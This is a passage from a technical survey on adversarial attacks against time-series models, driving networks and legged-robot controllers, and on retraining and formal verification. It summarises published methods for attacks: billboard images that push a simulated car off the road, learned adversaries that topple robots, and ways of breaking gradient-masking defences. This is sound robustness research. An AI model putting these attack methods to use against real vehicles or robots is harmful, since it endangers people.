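In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) analyse this growth in Spacetime, an SSM that forecasts time series. Spacetime's encoder reads past values, and its decoder produces the forecast, feeding its own predictions back into itself. For a simplified linear version, they show that the bound on the forecast error can grow exponentially with the input length if the encoder's spectral radius exceeds 1, and with the forecast length if the spectral radius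 of the decoder's feedback loop exceeds 1.

In tests of these predictions on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose with both lengths. However, in the runs that varied the input length, the encoder's reported radius was between 0.87 and 0.93. The encoder was therefore stable, so these runs do not test what happens when it is unstable.

Mamba's factors stay below 1, so its linear update cannot enlarge a disturbance already in the state. A new disturbance can still have a large effect by changing the factor. If the state is 10 and a slightly wrong reading lowers a from 0.95 to 0.90, the next state is off by 0.5, even if the reading adds almost nothing directly. This effect grows with the stored value. Anand and Pappas cite Qi and colleagues, who concluded that SSMs with input-dependent updates may suffer from an "error explosion".

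### Saturated gates

An LSTM's forget gate can cause failures by erasing too much or by preserving false content. The network computes the gate's value by passing a score through the sigmoid function, which saturates when the score is strongly negative or positive. A score of −6 gives 0.0025 and erases the cell state almost completely in one step, while a score of 6 gives 0.9975 and preserves nearly everything, including false content.

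Suppose a sensor sticks at the end of its range, the forget and input gates both stay near 1, and each step adds nearly 1 to one entry of the cell state. After 20 steps that entry is close to 20. The LSTM passes it through tanh, which already reaches 0.995 at an input of 3. When the sensor recovers, the output barely responds to the correct readings until about 17 equally strong updates in the opposite direction bring the entry down to about 3.

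An LSTM can take longer than a single Mamba layer to recover from a disturbed input. Mamba's forgetting factor depends on the layer's input, so it returns to normal when the input does, although the erased content stays lost. An LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state, and a disturbed hidden state can help keep them at extreme values after the input has returned to normal.

Gradient attacks are badly suited to finding this failure because the gradient nearly vanishes when the gate saturates, as it did for the tanh unit in the earlier example. At a score of 6, the gradient is about a hundredth of its maximum, so it gives an attack little information about which input would bring the gate out of saturation. The boundary coverage in testRNN is a more direct way to look for this failure because it tracks high values of the forget gate, but it is unknown how many of the errors testRNN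 found came from saturated gates.

### Evidence from time series

Le Mercier and colleagues tested erasure only on text, as did Bonetto. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) uses images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels, which are slightly closer to sensor data. The paper reports that SSMs favour recent inputs, which makes them vulnerable to changes in the last pixels, including changes that steer the model to a chosen label. Older content fades in the ordinary course of processing, without a special input to trigger it.

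Anand and Pappas attacked an SSM, Spacetime, on measured data. The attack raised the mean absolute error from 0.012 to 0.069 on San Francisco road traffic, but only from 10.6 to 12.1 on river flow. They also tried a gradient-free attack that multiplies all the input values by the same factor. With a detector that checks the size of the forecast error, this attack raised the traffic error to 0.261, compared with 0.069 for the gradient attack. These results show that an SSM can fail on measured data, but they do not show that its memory is the cause. Spacetime's update does not depend on the input, so the model could not have shown the kind of erasure that Mamba allows.

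*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compares Mamba with a transformer on daily stock data. Both models had a mean squared error of about 0.0018 on unaltered inputs. Under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.1, Mamba's error rose 17-fold to 0.0314, while the transformer's error nearly doubled to 0.0034. Strong random noise raised Mamba's error to 0.0325 and left the transformer's almost unchanged.

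This is weaker evidence against Mamba than it appears, because neither model predicted returns better than a constant guess. A model that ignored its inputs would be just as accurate and perfectly robust in this test, and the transformer may have come close to ignoring them. Roy and colleagues therefore decline to rank the two designs. The results also do not show whether Mamba forgot too much stored content or reacted too strongly to new content, because the attack did not separate the two effects.

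A test for erasure on sensor data can use two recordings with different beginnings, such as one from a tank that has been filling and one from a tank that has been draining. The tester appends the same readings to both and tracks the distance between the model's two states, which normally shrinks slowly. The tester then repeats the test with the same brief disturbance inserted into both recordings before the shared readings. If the distance immediately drops to almost nothing, and a burst of ordinary readings of the same length does not do the same, the disturbance has erased the model's memory of how the recordings differed. A gradient search can look for the disturbances that shrink the distance most, within the sensor's physical limits. The tester can also try natural disturbances, such as a knock, a gap in transmission or the spike when power returns.

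## Failures found in robots and vehicles, and the effect of retraining

Robots and cars work in a closed loop, like the pendulum that Khazraei and colleagues attacked, so one wrong output changes the next measurement. Later outputs may correct the error or enlarge it. A test on recordings is open-loop because the model's outputs don't affect the next input.

### How a loop corrects or compounds an error

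Suppose a network learned to steer from recordings of a driver who never strayed more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Within that half metre, the network halves the car's distance from the centre at every step. Further out, where the recordings contain no examples, its steering increases the distance by a fifth. An error that moves the car 0.4 m off centre soon disappears, while one that moves it 0.6 m off keeps growing:

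0.40 → 0.20 → 0.10 → 0.05 m

0.60 → 0.72 → 0.86 → 1.04 m

*LaWanle* (2026) describes the second pattern as a general weakness of models that learn by imitating human drivers. The models' errors compound once the car enters situations the driver did not encounter. An open-loop test cannot detect this, because the recorded car always returns to the driver's path.

Open-loop scores still carry some information about driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares vision-language models' rankings on questions about traffic scenes with their rankings on closed-loop driving. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.66 for the simplest group of questions and 0.42 for the group that required the most reasoning.

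A loop also gives a model more chances to detect a mistake, but it may not use them. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in simulated scenes with an obstacle ahead. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of scenes at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones. The researchers then placed a stationary vehicle in another simulator and let the model replan repeatedly as it approached. The failure worsened, although nobody had altered the model's inputs to cause errors. The models in both studies build on transformers, so they have no recurrent state.

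### Why steering errors often come to nothing

In other cases the loop compensates for errors that look serious in the network's output. In *DeepManeuver*, von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) studied this with a simulated car and DAVE-2, a network without memory that computes each steering angle from a single camera image. The attack changes the picture on a roadside billboard to try to make the car leave the road.

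A single wrong steering angle rarely achieves that, because the car can turn its wheels only so far and so fast and so carries out only part of an extreme command. A new angle, computed from the next image, then replaces the wrong one. In the simulation, the camera delivered 15 images a second, and full steering at 40 km/h turned the car by about 30 degrees per second. Even if the car obeyed a full-steering command at once, it would turn by only about 2 degrees before the next image arrived.

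An attacker can try to prolong the error by designing one picture that misleads the network on many images. DeepBillboard, an older method, records images as the car drives past normally and optimises the picture on all of them. But if the picture works, the car leaves its normal path and its camera captures the billboard from positions that the recording does not include. The rest of the recording becomes less applicable as the early deviation grows.

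DeepManeuver therefore runs the simulator during the attack. After each step, it adds the new image to the collection and adjusts the picture by PGD. The adjustment is meant to move the network's output on the newest image towards the target angle while keeping its outputs on the earlier images matched to the steering that brought the car to its present position. If those earlier outputs changed, the adjusted picture might no longer lead the car there. Su and colleagues imposed a similar consistency on sensor readings that appear in several windows.

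The table gives the share of runs in which the car left the road or crashed. Each range covers three billboards with grids of 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 coloured squares. For each combination of road, direction and grid, von Stein and colleagues generated 50 pictures per method and tested each picture ten times.

| Road | Forced turn | DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | left | 0–0.6% | 21.0–30.4% |
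| Straight | right | 98.7–99.4% | 88.6–99.8% |
| Right-hand curve | left | 0.2–17.6% | 3.4–54.6% |
| Right-hand curve | right | 6.3–47.2% | 81.6–100% |
| Left-hand curve | left | 0–1.4% | 0–9.2% |
| Left-hand curve | right | 0–67.6% | 6.0–85.6% |

On the straight road, DeepBillboard forced the car off to the left in only 3 of 1,500 runs, but almost always managed to force it off to the right. Von Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained more right turns than left. An engineer could treat this as a candidate failure mode, since it recurs across pictures and has a plausible common cause. Averaged over all combinations, DeepManeuver's success rate was 20.7 percentage points higher than DeepBillboard's. The researchers had to rebuild DeepBillboard because its published code did not run, so the size of the gap depends partly on their version.

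Average steering error, a common measure of damage to the network's output, was a poor predictor of the car's behavior. With the finest grid on the straight road, DeepBillboard shifted the steering by an average of 0.022 to the left, as intended, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the car never left the road. DeepManeuver's average shift was 0.033 to the right, the wrong direction, yet 21.0% of its runs succeeded. The average combines successful and failed runs, and it does not show whether small errors added up when the car was near the edge.

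The second reason for the car's resilience may not apply to recurrent networks. DAVE-2 processes each image independently, so a disturbed image does not affect its response to a later clean one. A recurrent network could retain information from a disturbed image in its hidden state and continue to steer wrongly after the car has passed the billboard.

### Smooth trajectories to the wrong place

Many driving systems predict a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds, instead of a steering angle. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models in a test car at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. The models received live data, but their predictions did not steer the car, so the test was open-loop.

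Each of the three models takes 97 numbers that describe a single moment, and none has memory of earlier moments. The numbers include the car's speed and heading, its position in the lane, the curvature of the road and the ten nearest road users. The model then predicts 20 future positions, with headings and speeds. The first model is a feed-forward network that imitates human drivers. The second is a transformer that applies attention to the road users. The third has the same design as the first, but its training also rewards trajectories that a separate network cannot distinguish from human ones.

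The average displacement error is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the 20 steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step. The attacks could change each of the 97 numbers by 0.05. The ranges cover the three intersections, and all errors are in metres.

| Model | Final error, no attack | FGSM, average | FGSM, final | PGD, average | PGD, final |
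|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.05–0.06 | 1.11–1.15 | 1.90–1.92 | 3.24–3.90 | 5.30–7.99 |
| Transformer | 0.05–0.08 | 1.10–1.14 | 1.89–1.93 | 3.28–3.73 | 5.36–6.81 |
| Feed-forward, adversarial imitation | 0.05–0.06 | 1.12–1.52 | 1.92–2.95 | 3.24–3.90 | 5.27–7.97 |

PGD caused about three times as much average error as FGSM. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward network is affected most by PGD, but their figures support this only at the second intersection. At the first, that network had the smallest errors of the three.

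The attacked trajectories were often smooth enough for a car to follow, but they left the lane, bent too sharply or overshot the exit of a turn. A monitor that checks only for physically impossible movements would accept such a path. To reject it, the monitor would have to compare it with the lane, using map data that the disturbance has not affected.

However, the perturbation budget makes the size of these errors hard to interpret. Mohan and colleagues applied the same limit of 0.05 to every number without rescaling. This limit shifts a position in metres by only 5 cm, but if curvature is measured per metre, as is usual in engineering, it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that drives 20 m along that bend ends up about 9 m to the side of the straight line, which is more than the largest final error in the table. A model that followed the reported bend correctly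 would produce a smooth trajectory to the wrong place, so some of the error may come from false information about the road instead of a fault in the model.

The attack also altered numbers that can only be 0 or 1, such as the entries that mark whether a road user is present. The car's software would never produce a value of 0.95 there. Mohan and colleagues plan to attack parts of the input separately to see how much each contributes.

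Even a real 8 m error in one prediction would not necessarily move a car by 8 m, because a car normally follows only the beginning of each predicted path before the model computes a new one. To move the car that far, the error would have to persist over many predictions, as the billboard's effect had to persist over many images.

### Making a walking robot fall

A controller has less time to correct an error in a legged robot than in a car in the middle of its lane. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of small disturbances that make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall. They tested two controllers. The simpler is a feed-forward network with no memory that reads only the current state of the body. The other, which they call the Miki policy after its developer, contains gated recurrent units and also receives recent joint positions and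 a scan of the ground. A team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves, and it rarely fails in the field.

Against the Miki policy, the adversary could alter three kinds of signal:

| Altered signal | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 radians per second |
| Estimated roll, pitch and yaw of the body | ±3° |
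| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each alteration could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in a step of 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum. Shi and colleagues based the 3-degree limit on experience. When they compared the robot's own estimate of its orientation with a motion-capture system, the error reached almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. They did not alter the joint sensor readings because the errors in those are negligible.

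The adversary is a second network, which reads the same measurements as the controller and chooses the next disturbance. It learns by reinforcement learning over many simulated walks, much as in adaptive stress testing, but without a reward for likely disturbances. Training maximises

Σ γᵗ · [−alive(t) + aux(t)] − λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

The term alive(t) is 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point at every step before that. The term aux(t) adds points for tilting the body, shaking it or pushing the motors beyond their torque limits, which guides the search before the first fall. The factor γ is below 1, so later steps count less.

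The last term keeps the disturbance smooth. It multiplies the norms of the adversary's layer weights, and this product limits how sharply the adversary's output can change with its input. Without this term, the learned attack jumped back and forth between its extreme values, which real orientation errors rarely do.

Defining failure as a fall mattered. When Shi and colleagues instead rewarded the adversary for lowering the controller's own training score, the simpler controller did not fall. That score mostly measures how well the robot follows commands and saves effort, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly.

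The simpler controller had to keep the robot walking straight ahead on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N along each axis. Four standard tests with constant, changing or sudden random pushes never toppled the robot in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary toppled it every time. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the commands. Three succeeded, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similarly restricted information and control took 1.38 seconds.

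Under the Miki policy, the robot never fell when an adversary altered only the commands, only the orientation or only the forces within the limits, but it did fall when the adversary altered any two of them. Testing each signal separately would therefore have found no failures. On stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards the edge and tipped it over several seconds later. A search over single moments would miss this delayed failure.

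Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the real robot, using false commands and false orientation estimates but no forces. In both simulation and reality, the robot stayed upright with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees. The team stopped the physical test before the robot hit the ground. This is stronger physical evidence than that from the studies of wearables and industrial plants, although the false values still entered through software. The robot's own orientation errors can be as large, but to cause a fall they would also have to follow a harmful sequence and coincide with unfavourable commands.

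With the same limits, Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot whose conventional controller plans its movements from a physical model, so the weakness is not unique to neural networks. Nobody compared versions of the Miki policy with and without its recurrent memory, so the experiments do not show whether that memory helped or hindered the attack.

### Retraining on the attacks

Once an attack has found failures, engineers can add them to the training. Adversarial training does this continuously. For every training example, it looks for the most damaging change within the budget and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example:

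minimise over the weights: average of max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Shi and colleagues used a milder form of retraining for the Miki policy. During further training in simulation, each robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this probability low because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious.

Retraining made the recurrent controller more robust. It withstood newly trained adversaries, even when the limit on the orientation error rose from 3 to 5 degrees, and the real robot stayed upright while an operator pushed it. The controller followed commands almost exactly as well as before, and its average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains.

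The simpler controller shows that retraining can fix only part of a failure mode. Shi and colleagues first trained an adversary that could push the robot to only one side, then retrained the controller on its attacks. A new adversary that could push to either side toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing the other way. In a related experiment, they had to retrain the controller on attacks from each side in turn before it resisted both.

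In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot against an adversary that also chooses when to attack. At each step, the adversary can leave the robot alone or disturb its measurements and movements, and it is penalized for each attack. The adversary learned to save its attacks for vulnerable moments, such as the step from flat ground onto stairs. Training alternated between improving the adversary and the controller. The paper's main text does not specify whether the controller has memory.

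In simulation, controllers trained with random disturbances failed every trial against this adversary, while those trained against it succeeded in 95.7% of trials. The test resembled the training, so this gain is unsurprising. Trials with the real robot are more informative because they included no attacks. The table compares the success rates of two controllers over 50 trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with selective attacks |
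|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues report a 40% improvement. The average success rate rose from 65.4% to 90.4%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or 38% of the starting value. Some of the gain may come from additional training, because the selective method continues from a controller that has already been trained. The comparison is fair only if the other controller trained for as long.

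Attacking at every step during training worked less well. In simulation without disturbances, controllers trained this way performed worse than those trained with random disturbances, and their performance fell further as the attacks got stronger.

### When robustness makes a robot worse

Lechner and colleagues found that retraining had much larger drawbacks for a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One of its networks recognises gestures that switch the following on and off. The other, described earlier, chooses movements from laser scans with 541 distance readings each. Both are convolutional and have no memory.

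Lechner and colleagues retrained the movement network to stop it from choosing "forward" with an object right in front of the robot. They defined regions of scans for which the network must never choose forward, and added the worst loss within each region to the training objective. They calculated an upper bound on that loss with interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values that each number in the network can take. Because the bound covers every scan in a region, it can prove that the network never chooses forward there, whereas ordinary adversarial training can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

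They trained networks at three levels of strictness and drove the robot through seven scenarios with each.

| Training | Scans that rule out moving forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | three neighbouring readings of at most 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | one reading of at most 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
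| Level 3 | one reading of at most 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Retraining removed the specified failure mode, since none of the three stricter networks can choose "forward" for a scan in its forbidden regions, but it introduced another. The level 1 network failed when driving around boxes and through a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed at a gate. All the failures at these two levels occurred while the robot moved forward, with scans close to the border of the forbidden regions. Lechner and colleagues had predicted this conditional error. Where objects are near but not dangerously near, the robot has to move forward even though its scan resembles a forbidden one.

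The gesture network had a different result. Lechner and colleagues trained it on images in which FGSM could change each colour value by 0, 1 or 2 steps out of 255. Over seven scenarios, the robot misread 2 gestures after ordinary training (0 steps), 2 after training with one step and 18 after training with two. The mildest adversarial training therefore did no measurable harm on the robot, which the paper's title, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, obscures.

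A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, asked whether newer techniques reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training. They trained 456 models for three robot tasks. For one task, networks without memory estimated the curvature of the road from single camera images and steered a simulated car. The team compared a small convolutional network with a much larger one and a vision transformer, and also tested a smoother activation function and two changes to the training. Each network drove 200 times in summer and winter, the seasons in its training data, and 200 times in autumn and at night.

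After training with large budgets, the larger network and the transformer left the road less often than the small network, but no model drove safely at the largest budgets. The smoother activation function made closed-loop driving worse, although it had helped in earlier work on still images. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle the autumn and night conditions. The newer techniques improved the balance between accuracy and robustness by single-digit amounts, while the harm from adversarial training was about ten times as large.

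These results are compatible with the gains in walking robots, because the training differed. Shi and colleagues limited the disturbances to sizes and rates of change that a real robot might meet. A forbidden region for the laser scanner, by contrast, includes any combination of distances up to 3 or 4 m, even ones that no room could produce. A network that has to answer correctly on impossible scans may have less capacity left for real ones. The walking controllers also trained in a simulator that supplied unlimited new experience, whereas the laser network learned from 2,705 recorded scans and the gesture network from 1,825 images.

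The number of attacks during training probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues found that constant attacks harmed the humanoid's controller, while selective ones improved it. They also found that too few attacks bring little benefit, since performance in whole-body movements first improved and then declined as the penalty per attack rose.

A tester can keep some failures out of the retraining data to find out whether retraining has removed a failure mode or only the failing inputs already found. For the activity classifier that mistakes slow walking for standing, the tester could retrain on altered windows from half of the slow walkers and then attack windows from the other half. If those windows still fail as often as before, the network has learned to recognise particular people's windows but not slow walking. Shi and colleagues used the same logic when they tested with pushes from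 the other side.

The retrained model also has to be tested on its ordinary task in a closed loop, because accuracy on recordings does not show how much worse it now performs that task. The mildest retraining lowered the gesture network's validation accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and the robot misread no more gestures than before. The same retraining lowered the laser network's accuracy by 7.9 points, but that robot could no longer get through a narrow hallway.

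## What a failed attack proves

After retraining a controller, engineers attack it again, as Shi and colleagues did with their walking robots. If the new attack finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by running the controller once on the altered input. If it finds none, the controller may have no failures within the limits set for the attack, or the search may have missed them.

A claim of robustness covers every change within the budget, and no test can try them all. The activity classifier's window contains 384 numbers, so even an attack that only moves each number up or down by exactly ε has 2³⁸⁴ options, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, and the most damaging change may not be among them.

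### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

A verifier tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the model's output beyond a stated limit. Such a proof is called a certificate. Suppose an attack changes the label on 300 of 1,000 sequences, and a verifier certifies 500 of the others for the same budget. The remaining 200 are undecided, because the attack found no failure and the verifier found no proof. Between 50% and 70% of the sequences are therefore robust within the budget. This range can only narrow, as better attacks lower the upper figure or better verifiers raise the lower one. If a sequence is both certified and successfully attacked, one of the tools has a bug or the two used different budgets.

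Testers can combine attacks by counting a sequence as broken if any attack breaks it. On the CERN classifier, the stronger of two attack libraries left the label unchanged on 79.4% of the windows. The true share of windows that resist attack is at most 79.4%, and it is lower if the weaker library broke any window that the stronger one missed.

A stable label can also be wrong. If the model had mislabelled 40 of the 500 certified sequences from the start, it would be provably right on only 460.

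### Why an attack fails on a fragile model

A gradient can vanish where a larger change would still flip the answer, as with the saturated tanh unit in the three-reading example. The loss can also make the gradient vanish. Suppose a classifier scores the correct class 1.1 higher than any other, and someone multiplies all its scores by 100. Every label stays the same, and so does the distance from each window to its nearest error. But the gap is now 110, and the usual classification loss depends on the exponential of minus that gap, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient rounds to exactly zero, and FGSM leaves the window unchanged. An attack that maximises the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, without the exponential, still has a gradient to follow.

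Preprocessing can hide the gradient too. Rounding the readings makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. If the software adds random noise before classifying, each gradient reflects one draw of the noise and may point the wrong way for the next draw. Gradients can also be misleading without preprocessing, as they were for Zizzo and colleagues.

An attack can also fail because of its settings. Ten PGD steps of 0.001 can move a reading by at most 0.01, which leaves most of a 0.05 budget unused. Whatever its settings, an attack will miss a failure if the budget excludes the change that causes it, such as the altered timing that caused errors in the handwriting models of Tamura and colleagues.

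### Defences that fell to adapted attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on missing, random or misleading gradients, which had been mistaken for robustness. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

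They adapted each attack to the defence. When a defence included a step such as rounding, they ran that step as normal but computed the gradient using the derivative of a similar smooth function. For example, treating rounding as if it left each reading unchanged gives a slope of 1 instead of 0. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws, so the attack worked against the typical noise instead of one sample.

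Researchers then began to test their defences with adapted attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose developers had already tried such tests. One defence was designed to protect speech recognisers. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and raised an alarm if the result did not match the start of the full transcript. The adapted attack made both transcripts wrong in the same way.

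Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that reveal a broken attack. An iterated attack should find at least as many errors as a single-step one, a larger budget should never yield fewer errors, and an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every input. Attacks that don't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. The LSTM results of Ma and colleagues on driving data and of Baronov and colleagues on PowerCons, both described earlier, fail the first check.

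Recent work on time series applies these lessons unevenly. Fink and colleagues confirmed that the failures they found also occurred in the real CERN software, and Bonetto tested his detector against attackers who knew how it worked. Roy and colleagues measured a small rise in a transformer's error on stock data under FGSM, but this is weak evidence of robustness because FGSM takes only one step.

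### Bounding the state step by step

The simplest way to compute a certificate is interval arithmetic, the range-tracking method that Lechner and colleagues used on their robot's network.

Take the three-reading network again:

h(t) = tanh(0.9 h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0

The readings are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, and each may change by up to 0.05. The first reading lies between 0.25 and 0.35, and tanh rises with its input, so

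tanh(0.25) = 0.245 ≤ h(1) ≤ tanh(0.35) = 0.336

At the second step, 0.9 h(1) lies between 0.220 and 0.303 and the reading lies between −0.15 and −0.05. Their sum lies between 0.070 and 0.253, so

0.070 ≤ h(2) ≤ 0.248

The width of the range has grown from 0.091 to 0.177. A third step gives a range from −0.087 to 0.171, which includes both positive and negative answers, so there is no certificate. In this case the model really is fragile, because the lower end is the state that FGSM reached. With a budget of 0.015, the final range runs from 0.006 to 0.083, which proves that the answer stays "positive".

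These bounds are exact because each reading enters the calculation only once. In a gated network, the same quantity enters more than once, and interval arithmetic treats the two uses as independent. In a GRU, the update gate z mixes old state and new content n:

h(t) = z(t) · h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) · n(t)

Suppose the state starts between 0.4 and 0.6, the gate can take any value between 0.5 and 0.7 at each step, and the new content is 0.5. At the first step, the gate times the old state lies between 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. One minus the gate, times the new content, lies between 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives a range from 0.35 to 0.67 for the new state.

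| | Range by interval arithmetic | Width | True range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After one step | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.14 |
| After two steps | 0.325 to 0.719 | 0.394 | 0.451 to 0.549 | 0.098 |

The upper end of 0.67 uses a gate of 0.7 in the first term and 0.5 in the second, although both terms share the same gate value. The true state moves closer to 0.5 at every step, while the computed range widens. If the label changed at 0.7, interval arithmetic would fail to certify the window after two steps, even though the true state cannot exceed 0.549 at that point.

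### Linear bounds and gates

Newer verifiers reduce this error by bounding each number with linear functions of earlier numbers, which preserve some of the dependence among the numbers. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes the calculation for simple recurrent networks. The verifier computes the range of the input to each activation function, then encloses the function between two straight lines over that range.

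One example uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the input lies between −0.04 and 0.09, two parallel lines with a slope of 0.09/0.13, or about 0.69, enclose the function. The gap between the lines is about 0.028, which is the error that the approximation introduces.

The verifier then works backwards from the score of each class. At every step it replaces the activation functions with their upper or lower lines, whichever keeps the bound valid, until only the readings remain:

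score ≤ constant + Σ c(t) · x(t)

Within an L-infinity budget of ε, the right-hand side can exceed its value on the unaltered window by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The same sum, with gradients as the coefficients, is used to estimate the damage from FGSM. The verifier's result is a limit rather than an estimate because its lines hold over the whole range. A similar calculation gives a lower bound. The verifier certifies the window if the current label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound.

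POPQORN, published in 2019, introduced this approach for recurrent networks. LSTMs are harder to verify because they multiply gates by other changing quantities. The product of a sigmoid and a tanh forms a curved surface over two inputs, so the verifier needs one plane above the surface and one below it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) review how later tools chose these planes in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. Cert-RNN (2021) used tangents to tighten the sigmoid and tanh bounds, and treated different cases of the product separately. Prover, a polyhedral verifier by Ryou and colleagues (2021), samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the plane closest to them. The plane might cut through the surface between the samples, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

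Prover fits the upper and lower planes separately. DeepPrism, a new tool by Lin and colleagues, fits both at once by minimising a weighted sum of their tilt and the distance between them at the centre. The table compares the share of handwritten digits that each of three verifiers certified for LSTMs with a budget of 0.012. RNN-Guard is a verifier from 2023. A frame is the part of the image that the network reads in one step.

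| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

Each row is a different network, so the drop from four frames to seven may be partly because the networks really are less robust. Within a row, the network is the same, so the differences come only from the verifier. In the last row, a tester who had only Prover would know that at least 14% of the digits were robust, although the true figure was at least 53%.

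More computation also tightens the bounds. The verifier can divide the range of the two inputs into smaller areas, fit planes to each, and combine the planes. On a two-layer LSTM with a budget of 0.020, the certified share rose from 7% with one way of cutting the range in two to 64% with sixteen rectangles, and the computation took just over twice as long.

When the linear bounds fail, Lin and Hong divide the problem differently, by picking an influential unit whose input range includes zero and treating the negative and positive parts as separate cases. ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the error at that unit disappears. Every altered input falls into one of the two cases, so proving both certifies the window. The method splits early time steps first, because an error there passes through all the later ones. The number of cases can double with every split, so the method has to limit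 the number of splits.

The tests used the first 50 sequences of each dataset and raised the budget in steps of 0.001 until the plain linear bounds failed. For a tanh network with 16 units reading images in 8 steps, splitting then restored the proof for 35 of the 50 sequences. This fell to 16 with 32 steps, and to one for a network with 128 units reading pen strokes in 45 steps. The LSTMs had 4 to 32 units and read at most 7 steps. With the largest LSTM and the longest sequences, splitting restored 8 of 50 proofs. These counts show only that splitting extends the provable budget by at least one small step. They don't measure the share of sequences it certifies at a budget an engineer would care about.

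The activity classifier's window has 128 steps, almost three times as many as the longest sequence in these tests, so a tester might have to accept a wide gap between the two bounds for an LSTM of that length. As Lin and Hong note, a failed proof does not show that the input is fragile, just as a failed attack does not show that it is robust. A successful proof covers only its stated budget. For example, a proof for independent changes of 0.012 does not cover a larger shift across a whole channel caused by the phone slipping.

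### Stability for signals of any length

Control theory offers a guarantee for all signals at once. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, apply a property called incremental input-to-state stability to recurrent networks. It compares two runs, a and b, of the same network:

‖h_a(t) − h_b(t)‖ ≤ β(‖h_a(0) − h_b(0)‖, t) + γ(largest difference between the inputs so far)

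The function β is the remaining effect of different starting states, which shrinks to zero over time. γ is zero when the inputs are the same and grows with the difference between them. If run b is run a under attack, both runs start in the same state, so γ(ε) limits how far the attack can ever move the state.

The tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 has this property. Each step keeps at most 0.9 of the existing difference and adds at most ε, so

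|h_a(t) − h_b(t)| ≤ 0.9ᵗ · |h_a(0) − h_b(0)| + 10ε

With ε = 0.05, no attack can move the state by more than 0.5, however long the signal is. But Deka and colleagues' bound can grow exponentially with time. The unit with a recurrent weight of 2 lacks the property, because a tiny difference between its starting states can grow and never fade.

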